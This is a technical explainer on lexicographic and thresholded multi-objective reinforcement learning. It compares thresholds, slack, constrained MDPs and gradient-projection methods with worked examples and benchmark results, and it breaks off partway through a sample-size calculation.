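A thresholded comparison of two vectors lowers every entry that exceeds its threshold to that threshold, then compares the results lexicographically. The last objective has no threshold. Policies A, B and C have the vectors (−0.010, 1), (−0.010, 5) and (−0.011, 100), where the first entry is safety. With a safety threshold of −0.0105, A and B tie on safety and C falls short, so B ranks first, as it does under strict priority. With a threshold of −0.02, all three tie on safety and C ranks first.

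This order is complete and transitive, but Debreu's theorem still applies to it. Below the threshold τ it is still the ordinary lexicographic order, so it has no utility function if the first entry can take a continuum of values there. If the order instead ignores the second objective below the threshold, the function that equals x when x is below τ, and τ + 1 + arctan(y)/π otherwise, represents it. But if x and y are expected returns, this function is not an expected return, so it does not provide a scalar reward.

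Slack does not define a ranking of policies, because the limit depends on which policies are available. Suppose the slack on the probability of harm is 0.0015. Among A, B and C, the lowest probability of harm is 0.010, so the limit is 0.0115. All three policies are within it, and the agent chooses C. If a policy D with a harm probability of 0.009 and a task value of 0 becomes available, the limit falls to 0.0105, which rules out C, and the agent chooses B. The agent does not choose D, but adding it reverses the choice between B and C, which no fixed ranking of the four policies can produce.

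### Two versions of thresholded Q-learning

*Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning* keeps one table of action values per objective and filters the actions in each state, like the exact method. Gábor and colleagues, who introduced it in 1998, clipped the values in the tables. Their update for objective i is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← min(τᵢ, expected value of [rᵢ + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]),

where the maximum covers the actions that the higher objectives allow. All actions that reach the threshold then have exactly the same value, so the next objective can choose between them.

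Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found several problems with clipping values at a threshold. One is that an agent learning from experience clips individual samples, which biases the average. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an action leads with equal probability to a total reward of 0 or 10. Its expected value of 5 meets the threshold, but the clipped samples are 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the agent wrongly rejects the action.

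Clipping also leaves little room for error when a neural network estimates the values. For example, a safety objective might have a reward of −1 for a collision, a threshold of −0.2 and a discount rate of 0.99. In a safe state, the clipped value is −0.2. The update for the previous state multiplies this by 0.99 to get −0.198, then clips it back to −0.2. If the network's estimate for the safe state is too low by more than about 0.002, the updated value falls below the threshold, and a safe action appears unsafe.

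Li and Czarnecki therefore learn unclipped values and introduce slack when the agent selects an action. As in lexicographic Q-learning, the agent keeps actions whose value is within a tolerance of the best, but the tolerance is large enough to affect behaviour. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead keeps actions whose value is at least a set share of the best. A share below 1 works only for positive values. If the best safety value is −0.10, a share of 0.9 sets the limit at −0.09, which excludes even the best action.

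Li and Czarnecki tested their method in a traffic simulator, on a junction between a major and a minor road. The agent's objectives, in order, were to avoid impossible lane changes, avoid collisions, obey the rules on turning and giving way, and drive quickly and comfortably. Hand-written rules handled the first and last objectives, and the agent learned the other two. After up to 30 hours of training, 1,000 random test drives gave these violation rates:

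| Agent | Collisions | Failures to give way | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Slack, with a separate safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Li and Czarnecki also tried other weights for the scalar reward, with little improvement. But the agents with slack had the hand-written rules and a separate network for each learned objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the priority order. Li and Czarnecki also tuned the slack by hand before testing. Even the best agent crashed in about one drive in 28.

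### Why the Bellman equation fails

Q-learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the best value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. The equation requires that the best way to continue from a state not depend on how the agent got there, and a threshold on the total return violates this requirement.

Suppose a driver has a budget of $10 for tolls and does not care how much of it she spends. She reaches a town where she can take a pleasant road for $6 or a dull one for free. If she has spent $3 so far, she should take the pleasant road, for a total of $9. If she has spent $6, the pleasant road would bring the total to $12, so she should take the dull one. A table with one entry per town and road cannot represent both choices.

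Tercan and Prabhu use a similar example to show how a larger state solves the problem. The state records the remaining budget as well as the town. The agent gets no reward until the trip ends. If it stayed within budget, it is then rewarded for how pleasant the destination is. If it overspent, it gets a penalty proportional to the overspend. This reward is a scalar, so ordinary Q-learning applies. It also ranks completed trips as the threshold does, apart from ties between trips that overspend equally.

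The solution has practical drawbacks. Until the agent learns to stay within budget, every trip it completes earns a penalty, so it may learn to avoid finishing. If tolls vary by chance, an agent that maximises the average reward may also accept a small risk of overspending for a better destination. With several thresholds, the designer must first find out how many the agent can meet at once. The designer can add them in order of importance until no policy meets them all, but a learning algorithm can't easily tell an impossible combination from one that takes a long time to learn.

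### When thresholds beat weighted sums

Thresholds work better when the higher-priority objective gives a reward only at the end of an episode. A standard test is *Deep Sea Treasure*, in which a submarine searches a grid for one of ten treasures and loses a point for every step. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the original treasure values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The smallest is one step away and the largest is 19.

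A weighted sum can select only the smallest or the largest treasure. For example, the treasure worth 74 is 17 steps away. If each step subtracts w points, the agent prefers this treasure to the largest only if avoiding two extra steps saves more than 50 points, so w must be above 25. It prefers this treasure to the smallest only if 16 extra steps subtract less than 73 points, so w must be below about 4.6. No weight satisfies both conditions, and the other seven treasures in between have the same problem. A threshold of 70 on treasure, with speed as the second objective, selects the treasure worth 74.

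According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and others compared the methods in 2011 and found that thresholds did much better than weighted sums on problems of this shape. Weighted sums did better when the agent also received rewards along the way, because thresholded Q-learning did not account for rewards already collected. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) confirms the weakness of weighted sums. In its test, Q-learning with 11 settings of the weights left large gaps among the treasures, while an algorithm designed to find all the best trade-offs missed only one.

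The threshold's advantage is smaller if only averages matter. A submarine that goes for the largest treasure in 60 per cent of runs and the smallest in the rest averages 74.8 in treasure and 11.8 steps per run, which is better on both counts than collecting 74 in 17 steps every time. The threshold is useful if each run must bring back enough treasure, or if the policy must be deterministic.

### Thresholds on averages

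A threshold on an average causes a further problem when the environment is random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates this with a two-step task called *Space Traders*. A trader flies cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. Each flight can take one of three routes, and a failed flight ends the run.

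| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The trader wants at least an 88 per cent chance of completing the round trip and, subject to that, the shortest average time. The best deterministic policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Its average time is 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5, because a tenth of runs never reach the return flight.

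Thresholded Q-learning finds the reverse policy. The direct return from planet B has a 90 per cent chance of success, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect return, so the agent plans to return directly. From planet A, a direct outward flight would then give a total success chance of only 81 per cent, and teleporting 76.5 per cent, so the agent flies out indirectly. This policy also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but takes longer, at 19.9.

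Recording past rewards does not help here. The trader receives the reward for success only at the end, so its total for that objective is zero at planet B whichever route it took. The direct outward flight has used up part of the allowed risk, but the runs in which it failed never reach planet B. To choose correctly there, the trader would need to know how often its policy fails elsewhere.

This failure comes from the violation of independence. On its own, the direct return is better than the indirect one. A direct outward flight combines each return with the same 10 per cent chance of failure, which reverses the preference. Thresholded Q-learning chooses each flight as if such reversals could not happen.

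In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) trained the agent on this task 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. It found the best deterministic policy in only one run. Gradually reducing the learning rate made the values more stable, but all 20 runs then settled on the slower policy.

Ding and colleagues next changed the reward for a failed flight to −1 and adjusted the threshold to 0.76 to match. A direct outward flight then lowered the expected reward so far to −0.1, so the agent at planet B had information about the risk it had taken. All 20 runs found the right policy. But when the researchers added one state between the planets, so that the failure came a step later, the expected reward so far was again zero on arrival, and the agent went back to the slower policy.

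A more general remedy is to estimate how often runs reach each state and what happens in the runs that don't reach it. Ding and colleagues built an algorithm that combines these estimates with the action values, and it found the right policy in all 20 runs of the original task. They also describe a 2024 algorithm by Vincent that bases its choices on the entire history and usually succeeds, but its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states.

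Even an agent with the right information is sensitive to small errors near a threshold. In an example by Ding and colleagues, one action has the value (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6), and a first entry below the threshold reduces the utility by 100. Suppose the threshold is 8.8. (The paper prints 0.88, but both actions would meet that.) Overestimating the second action's first entry by 0.5 makes the action look acceptable, with a utility of 6. Its true utility is −94, so the agent loses 99 points compared with choosing the first action. With a weighted sum, the loss from choosing the wrong action cannot exceed the weighted error in the estimates.

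### The maze

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which occurs without any randomness. They classify objectives by when they pay out and by whether they push the agent to finish:

| Thresholded objective | Final objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect enough treasure at the end | Finish quickly | Succeeded in Deep Sea Treasure |
| Avoid a collision, which ends the run | Drive quickly and comfortably | Succeeded in urban driving |
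| Limit a cost that builds up along the way | Finish quickly | Failed in Vamplew's 2011 tests |
| Reach a goal | Avoid penalties on the way | Failed in the maze |

Thresholded Q-learning's success on some tasks doesn't guarantee that it will work on others. Space Traders has the same structure as Deep Sea Treasure, with a reward for success at the end and a penalty for time, but thresholded Q-learning fails on it because of the task's randomness. It also failed when Tercan and Prabhu tested it on a task with six objectives, in which the agent had to find a particular fruit on a branching tree.

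The maze is a small grid with the start directly below a penalty square and the goal directly above it. Going straight up takes two moves but incurs the penalty, while going around the square on the right takes four moves and avoids it. The first objective is to reach the goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival, and the second is to avoid the penalty, so the agent should go around.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9. At the start, moving up is worth 0.9 on the first objective, because the agent can reach the goal one move later. Moving right is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Pushing against the wall below leaves the agent where it is, and is worth 0.81, because it could still go straight up afterwards. No threshold gives the right behaviour:

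- Above 0.81, moving up is the only acceptable move or the nearest to acceptable. The agent goes through the penalty square and ignores the second objective.
- Between 0.729 and 0.81, pushing against the wall is also acceptable and incurs no penalty, so the agent stays at the start forever.
- At 0.729 or below, going around is acceptable too, but so is standing still at every square along the way. In the top right corner, moving left into the goal is worth 1 and pushing against the wall is worth 0.9. Both meet the threshold and neither incurs a penalty, so the agent has no reason to finish.

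Without discounting, every move is worth 1, including standing still. If the agent breaks ties at random, it may reach the goal by wandering, but a fixed rule for ties can keep it in the corner forever.

Slack does not work either. The slack must be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to allow the first move to the right, but less than 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to rule out pushing against the wall in the corner. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if the discount rate is below about 0.62, and designers usually choose a rate close to 1.

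The problem arises because each value is calculated as if the agent will head straight for the goal from the next step onwards, but at the next step the agent uses the same slack again. This does no harm in Deep Sea Treasure, because the time penalty makes the agent finish.

Tercan and Prabhu tried to correct the values by basing them on the action that the agent would choose next, but the values then oscillated. While the agent moves left from the corner, pushing against the wall is worth 0.9 and looks acceptable. Once the agent starts pushing, the estimated value of pushing falls with each update, to 0.81, then 0.729 and so on, until it is below the threshold. The agent then moves left again, the value of pushing recovers, and the cycle repeats.

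The effect of a fixed limit also depends on where the detour occurs. In a longer maze, values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to allow a detour near the start allows every later detour of the same length. Slack has the opposite effect, because a detour of two extra steps lowers the value by 0.171 when the agent is two squares from the goal, but by only 0.139 when it is four squares away. So slack that allows the late detour also allows the earlier one, even if only the late one is worth making. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that adjusting the policy as a whole is better, and propose a gradient method for doing so.

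### Planning with slack

When the transition probabilities are known, the designer can at least control how much slack accumulates. Wray and colleagues developed a planning algorithm for this, *lexicographic value iteration*, and tested it on semi-autonomous driving, where a driver wants both a short journey and little manual driving. Their model lets the order of the objectives depend on the state, so a tired driver might put less manual driving first. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extends the approach to agents that cannot observe the full state and tests it on road data from ten cities.

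Wray and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the desired policy if the slack is small enough. Tercan and Prabhu object that such slack is usually too small to express what people want. As with the tolerance in lexicographic Q-learning, limiting the total loss to Δ requires a slack of at most (1 − γ)Δ at each step. If a driver accepts a delay of six minutes and γ is 0.99, each choice may delay her by at most 3.6 seconds. The algorithm would reject a single detour of two minutes, although she has six minutes to spare.

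Tercan and Prabhu report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein instead ignored the bounds on slack in 2015, giving up the theoretical guarantee, and argued that the algorithm can still be useful in practice. A designer who does this can simulate the resulting policy to see how much it actually loses on the higher-priority objectives.

### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP also sets a fixed limit on an expected return, such as the trader's 88 per cent chance of success. If some policy meets the limit, thresholded comparison and the constrained MDP have the same best policies. If none does, the constrained problem has no solution, while thresholded comparison selects the policy that comes closest to meeting it. Skalse and colleagues see an advantage in strict priority because the designer does not need to know in advance what level of safety is achievable. Slack has this advantage too, but the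 level of risk it allows depends on the environment. If the indirect flights in Space Traders succeeded only 95 per cent of the time, the safest policy would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and a slack of 12 percentage points would allow a rate as low as 78 per cent.

The best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that the trader can do better than the best deterministic policy by choosing the outward route at random and always returning indirectly. If it teleports out 80 per cent of the time and flies out indirectly otherwise, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.88, which exactly meets the limit. Its average time is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy. They add that this variability may be unacceptable in some applications, so methods for finding good deterministic policies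 are still useful.

The best policy in a given state may also depend on where the agent started. A trader that starts at planet A should always take the indirect route back from planet B, because it used up all the permitted risk on the outward flight. A trader that starts at planet B with the same limit should teleport 80 per cent of the time, which gives an 88 per cent chance of success and an average time of 2. Under strict priority for success, both should take the indirect route.

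### Constraints, penalties and strict priority

The trader can also put a fixed penalty on failure and minimise the average time plus the expected penalty. Each method selects a different policy from the same set:

| Method | Outward route | Return route | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for success | Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Limit of 88%, deterministic policies only | Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
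| Limit of 88%, any policy | Teleport 80%, indirect 20% | Indirect | 88% | 11.2 |
| Penalty of 80 per failure | Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Penalty of 50 per failure | Teleport | Teleport | 72% | 0 |

Any penalty above 90 gives the same policy as strict priority, as expected in a finite environment. But no penalty makes the direct outward flight optimal. At exactly 90, teleporting out and flying out indirectly have the same score, as does every random mixture of the two. The best policy under the limit is therefore optimal at this penalty, but the agent has no reason to mix the two in the right proportions.

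Shakerinava and colleagues make a similar comparison for paths to a target beyond an unsafe region. They judge each path by its length and its risk, measured as the portion of the path inside the region. Strict priority gives the shortest path that goes around the region. A moderate penalty, or a limit on risk above zero, gives a shorter path that cuts through it. A limit of zero gives the same path as strict priority if there is a way around. If every path crosses the region, a limit of zero rules them all out, whereas strict priority selects the one with the least risk.

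## Policy-gradient methods that protect higher objectives

An agent that filters actions by their values has to compare every action in a state, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques. With thresholds or slack, it may also never reach its goal, as in the maze, because it chooses each action separately. *Policy-gradient methods* instead adjust the whole policy through its parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The agent estimates the gradient of its expected return with respect to θ from sampled runs, then moves θ a small step along that gradient.

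Each objective has its own gradient. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step along one then lowers the return on the other. A lexicographic method has to turn conflicting gradients into a single step that does not lower the return on the more important objective.

### Holding the first objective with a multiplier

Skalse and colleagues adapt two widely used algorithms. *Advantage actor-critic* (A2C) makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic, a second network, predicted. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) works similarly but penalises large changes to the policy in a single update. The lexicographic versions are called LA2C and LPPO.

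Suppose there are two objectives with expected returns J₁ and J₂. When J₁ stops improving, the algorithm records its level k₁. From then on, it maximises J₂ on the condition that J₁ stays above k₁ − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. A *Lagrange multiplier* λ enforces the condition by acting as a price on J₁. The price rises while J₁ is too low and falls, at most to zero, while J₁ is high enough. The updates are

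λ ← max(0, λ + η × (k₁ − τ − J₁))

θ ← θ + β₁∇J₁ + β₂(∇J₂ + λ∇J₁)

where ∇J₁ and ∇J₂ are the gradients and η, β₁ and β₂ are learning rates. Finishing one objective before starting the next would also work but could be slow. LA2C and LPPO therefore train on all the objectives at once and let β₂ shrink faster than β₁, so the policy settles on the first objective before the second has much influence. In one test, training on the objectives in turn gave fairly similar results.

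If we collect the terms, each step is

(β₁ + λβ₂)∇J₁ + β₂∇J₂.

This is the gradient of a weighted sum in which the first objective has the relative weight W = β₁/β₂ + λ. If β₁ is 0.01, β₂ is 0.001 and λ is 5, then W is 15. An ordinary algorithm with a scalar reward could therefore make any single update, but here W changes during training. It rises whenever J₁ falls too low, and it eventually grows without limit because β₂/β₁ tends to zero.

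A growing weight helps where no fixed weight is enough. In the earlier example of an agent that chooses a speed x, with harm x² and task value x, every finite weight leaves the agent moving. With a tolerance of τ, the agent may move at a speed of √τ, and the multiplier that holds it there is 1/(2√τ). A tolerance of 0.0001 gives a speed of 0.01 and a multiplier of 50, while a tolerance of 0.000001 gives a speed of 0.001 and a multiplier of 500. With no tolerance, no finite multiplier would work, so the tolerance has to shrink gradually.

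The multiplier can also take a long time to become large enough. Policy B ranks above policy C under strict priority, but under a weighted sum it does so only if the weight is above 95,000. Suppose training has drifted from B to C, which lowers J₁ by 0.001. With η = 0.01, the multiplier rises by at most 0.00001 per update, so it would need about 9.5 billion updates to reach 95,000. If the designer multiplies the first reward by 1,000, the shortfall becomes 1 and the necessary weight becomes 95, which takes only 9,500 updates. The designer therefore still has to choose sensible units, even though the method removes the need to choose a weight.

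Skalse and colleagues prove that their method inherits the guarantee of the algorithm it builds on. LA2C converges to a policy that is close to lexicographically best among similar policies. LPPO comes close to the best policy overall, but only under strong assumptions, including two-layer networks whose width grows without limit. One step of the proof assumes that if each objective has no misleading stationary points, a weighted sum of them has none either. This is false in general, since the sum of two single-peaked functions can have two peaks if the original peaks are far apart. The step can be repaired for expected returns with a shared discount rate, because a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary reward, to which the original guarantee applies.

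### Three safety benchmarks

Skalse and colleagues compared LA2C, LPPO and LDQN (a neural-network version of lexicographic Q-learning) with three algorithms for constrained problems, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC. They ran each algorithm ten times on each of three simulated tasks. The lexicographic algorithms minimised a safety cost first and then maximised reward. The constrained algorithms had fixed limits, such as an average cost of at most 10 in the first task, so the two groups were solving slightly different problems.

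In *CartSafe*, a cart swings a pole upright and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents that ignored safety, but plots of its runs show that it sometimes left the region. LA2C and LPPO were good at staying inside but earned less. Some policies earn a high reward without ever leaving the region, so all three lexicographic algorithms fell short of the best policy.

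*GridNav* is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. At each step, a random push moves the agent with probability 0.1. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward because, like Kagan's people huddled in the corner, it mostly stayed near the start. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. Strict priority ranks LDQN first because it had the lowest cost, although most people would prefer the agents that reached the goal.

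In *Intersection*, the agent drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. No algorithm had noticeably fewer collisions than an agent that acted at random. The algorithms still learned to earn more reward, and LA2C did about as well as agents trained on reward alone. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here, because they optimise the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is worrying for a designer who wants safety first, because the car gets better at reaching its destination without becoming safer, and the rising reward could make the training look successful.

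The networks in these tests were small. They had two layers of 24 neurons in CartSafe, two layers of 512 in Intersection and no hidden layers in GridNav.

### Projecting one gradient away from another

Tercan and Prabhu change the direction of the step instead of learning a price. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, x and y. The first objective is F₁ = −x² − y², with a threshold of −1, and the second is F₂ = 4x − 3y. At the point (0, −1), the first objective just meets its threshold, so the agent turns to the second. The gradients are

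g₁ = (0, 2) and g₂ = (4, −3).

Their dot product is −6, and they point about 127 degrees apart, so they conflict.

The simplest remedy, which Uchibe and Doya used in 2008, is to remove the part of g₂ that opposes g₁:

g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) × g₁ = (4, −3) + 1.5 × (0, 2) = (4, 0).

This projects g₂ onto a *half-space*, the set of directions at most 90 degrees from g₁. The result is at right angles to g₁. As with the image classifiers, this protects the first objective only approximately, because steps have finite size and F₁ is curved. A step of 0.1 × (4, 0) leads to (0.4, −1), where F₁ is −1.16, below its threshold. A smaller step reduces F₁ by less, but any step in this direction reduces it.

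Tercan and Prabhu therefore project onto a narrower *cone*, which contains only directions at most 90° − Δ from g₁. The designer chooses the safety margin Δ. With a margin of 10 degrees, the projection of g₂ is (3.37, 0.59), which points slightly towards improving F₁. With a step size of 0.1, the three directions have these effects:

| Direction | Change in F₁ | Change in F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No projection, (4, −3) | −0.85 | +2.50 |
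| Half-space, (4, 0) | −0.16 | +1.60 |
| Cone, (3.37, 0.59) | +0.002 | +1.17 |

The cone protects F₁ at the cost of about a quarter of the gain that the half-space allows on F₂. It works only if the step is small enough. For concave objectives whose gradients change at a rate of at most L, Tercan and Prabhu prove that F₁ does not fall if the step size is at most

2 × sin Δ × ‖g₁‖ / (L × sin(Δ + φ) × ‖g₂‖),

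where φ is the angle between the gradients. In the example L is 2, and the limit is just above 0.10. With a step size of 0.2, F₁ would fall by 0.23 in spite of the cone.

The limit is proportional to the length of g₁, which shrinks to zero as F₁ approaches its maximum. Cone projection is therefore better suited to thresholds, where the first objective can stop short of its maximum, than to strict priority. The proof also assumes concave objectives, but an expected return is rarely a concave function of a network's weights.

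Projection is another way of choosing weights. The half-space direction equals g₂ + 1.5 × g₁, and the cone direction equals 0.84 × (g₂ + 1.85 × g₁). LA2C and LPPO build up the weight from past shortfalls, while projection calculates a new weight from the current gradients at each step.

With more objectives, the algorithm works on the most important one that is below its threshold and projects its gradient onto the cone of each higher objective in turn. If the result lies outside any of the cones, the agent takes no step. A variant ignores objectives that exceed their thresholds by a chosen buffer. On a test problem with two parameters, where F₁ had a threshold of −0.5, the original algorithm reached −0.580 on F₂ and left F₁ at −0.450, which is 0.05 above its threshold. The variant reached −0.554 on F₂ with F₁ at −0.496, but it zigzagged across the threshold on the way. Both fell well short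 of the best F₂ that this threshold allows, which is about −0.44.

### Results on the mazes

Tercan and Prabhu combined cone projection with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that updates the policy after each episode. They first tested it in a maze with 20 squares, where avoiding penalty squares took priority over finishing quickly. With 7 of 10 random seeds, the agent learned a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of 100 test episodes. They then made reaching the goal the first priority and avoiding penalties the second, the order in which thresholded Q-learning fails. After 4,000 episodes, the agent had reached the same success rate with 4 of 10 seeds.

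This shows that the method can solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but that it is unreliable even in a tiny maze. Tercan and Prabhu expect algorithms more stable than REINFORCE to do better. On the fruit-tree task, which has 32 possible destinations, cone projection found the right fruit when the margin was well chosen, while projection onto half-spaces failed. The fruit-tree results are averages over only three seeds.

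The guarantee for cones would not cover these experiments even if its assumption of concavity held, because Tercan and Prabhu pass the projected direction to Adam. This standard optimiser rescales each parameter's step separately and mixes in earlier steps, so the actual step can point outside the cone.

### Repeated projection and random sub-problems

Projecting onto one half-space after another can undo earlier corrections. Suppose the two higher objectives have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the lowest has gradient (1, −3, 5), which agrees with the first but conflicts with the second. Projecting the lowest gradient to remove this conflict gives (−1, −1, 5), which now conflicts with the first. A single pass would stop here, although (0, 0, 5) improves the lowest objective without harming either of the higher ones.

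*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds the direction closest to the lowest objective's gradient among those that conflict with no higher objective. It uses *Dykstra's projection*, which projects onto each of the half-spaces in turn and repeats the cycle many times. Before each projection, it adds back what the previous projection onto the same half-space removed, so that the cycle converges to the closest permitted direction. A search with three objectives took 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers, but this advantage had disappeared with about a hundred objectives.

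The closest direction is often at right angles to the gradient of a higher objective, so that objective stops improving even if it is far from its best. Qiu and colleagues therefore choose a random objective N at each update, with equal probability. They follow its gradient as far as the objectives above N permit and ignore those below it. If no direction is possible, they move up to objective N − 1. With four objectives, at least a quarter of the updates follow only the first objective's gradient. The designer does not have to set any thresholds.

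They tested the method with PPO on a map of 10 by 10 units. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order. It observed only its own position and the positions of the goals, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. The table gives average returns for two goals after a million training steps, over ten seeds:

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
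|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without random sub-problems | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

A return of 100 means the agent never left the map, and a return of 0 for the obstacle means it never entered the obstacle. Only the full method completed all four objectives by the standard Qiu and colleagues set for each, including when they reversed the order of the goals. With a single goal, only the full method avoided the obstacle. Its return for the goal was 427, compared with 704 to 740 for the other methods, which cut through the obstacle.

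Projection alone did not secure the priority order, since the version without random sub-problems did better on the second goal than on the first. Qiu and colleagues explain that the agent visits few states early in training, so its gradient estimates are biased and harmful directions can look permissible.

LPPG-RL's success also depends on treating 96 out of 100 as good enough for the most important objective. Leaving the map ends an episode, so an average of 96 means some episodes ended early. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the random actions the agent still takes to explore. Under a strict comparison of the averages, LPPO would rank first even though it runs into the obstacle.

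A test on a simulated humanoid robot with 17 joints was much harder. Staying upright was the first priority, moving forward the second and saving energy the third. Over five seeds, LPPG-RL scored 543 for staying upright, while ordinary PPO with a weighted sum scored 571. PPO's lead is small compared with the variation between seeds. The robot earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright, so it fell after roughly 110 steps with both methods. LPPG-RL moved forward faster, scoring 108 against 62, and used less energy.

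The theory behind LPPG-RL has the weakness that led Tercan and Prabhu to use cones. Its convergence theorem limits the step size to the smallest value of

2 × (gᵢ·d) / (Lᵢ × ‖d‖²)

over the protected objectives, where d is the chosen direction. When d is at right angles to some gradient gᵢ, the limit is zero. This is the usual case when gradients conflict, so the theorem then permits no step at all. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the change in each return, but in the same case the bound is negative and allows the higher objective to get worse.

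### Filtering continuous actions

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends action filtering to continuous actions. The agent first learns action values Q₁ for the top objective with *soft Q-learning*, which rewards it for varying its actions as well as for its return. This helps it find many nearly optimal actions, which leaves it more options when it pursues the next objective. The agent then learns Q₂ for that objective under the usual filter, which permits only actions whose Q₁ is within ε of the best. It chooses each permitted action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power Q₂. If the only two permitted actions have Q₂ values of 1 and 2, it chooses them 27 and 73 per cent of the time. It never chooses a forbidden action, however high its Q₂.

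Rietz and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that lexicographic problems can have a scalar reward. Their reward adds 0 for a permitted action and minus infinity for a forbidden one. Minus infinity is not a real number, so this does not contradict the impossibility results, which concern real-valued rewards. The reward also depends on Q₁, and therefore on the environment, and the order it enforces has a slack of ε.

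The method lets a designer train objectives separately, combine them in priority order and then refine the result with stored data. Rietz and colleagues report success on simulated robot tasks where other methods traded the objectives off against each other. They prove convergence when the agent can calculate the values exactly, but with continuous actions the agent has to approximate them. Qiu and colleagues object that the method can fail if the objectives' values differ in scale, and that it has to search over a grid of actions, which takes a lot of computation.

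In 2022, Zhang, Lin, Han and Lv published a lexicographic actor-critic method for urban driving. It also allows some slack, but Tercan and Prabhu note that it defines the slack by the probabilities of actions instead of their values. According to Rietz and colleagues, the method has to check the actions one by one, so it cannot handle continuous steering.

### Local optima, noise and safety during training

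A policy-gradient method can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, and protecting a higher objective can make this more likely. Suppose an agent's higher objective is to avoid an obstacle, and it passes on the left although the route on the right is faster. Policies for continuous actions usually consist of an average direction plus random variation. To switch sides gradually, the agent would have to move its average direction through the obstacle, which would violate the higher objective. It therefore stays at a local lexicographic optimum, and most of the convergence theorems guarantee only this kind of optimum. An agent with "left" and "right" as separate actions could shift probability from one to the other without this problem.

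The methods also need accurate gradient estimates, especially when the first objective is close to its best value, because the true gradient is then nearly zero and a small error can reverse its sign. For the agent that chooses its speed, the harm at a speed of 0.01 changes at a rate of only 0.02. If the estimate of this rate has a typical error of 0.1, it has the wrong sign about 42 per cent of the time. Going faster then appears to reduce harm, so projection allows the agent to speed up. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm has a similar problem with rare events, because it uses the return from a single episode to decide whether an objective meets its threshold. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of disaster would pass this test in 99 episodes out of 100.

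Even with perfect estimates, the agent may be unsafe while it learns. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms learn a policy that is safe in the limit, but do not guarantee safety during training. In the map experiments, LPPG-RL's agent was still crossing the obstacle and leaving the map after 10,000 steps. Rietz and colleagues state that their method respects priorities during learning, but this applies only to the lower objectives, once the agent knows the values for the higher ones. The agent must still learn the top objective without any protection. If that objective is to avoid accidents, the agent must either have accidents or learn about them from a simulator or recorded data.

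## How much data a priority order needs

Under strict priority, the second objective matters only when two policies tie exactly on the first, but an agent that learns from experience has only estimates of how they perform. From a finite amount of data, it can learn that the policies differ on the first objective, or that any difference is small, but not that the difference is zero.

### Telling two risks apart

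Policies A and B cause serious harm with probability 0.010, and policy C with probability 0.011. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of episodes of each policy needed to tell B and C apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

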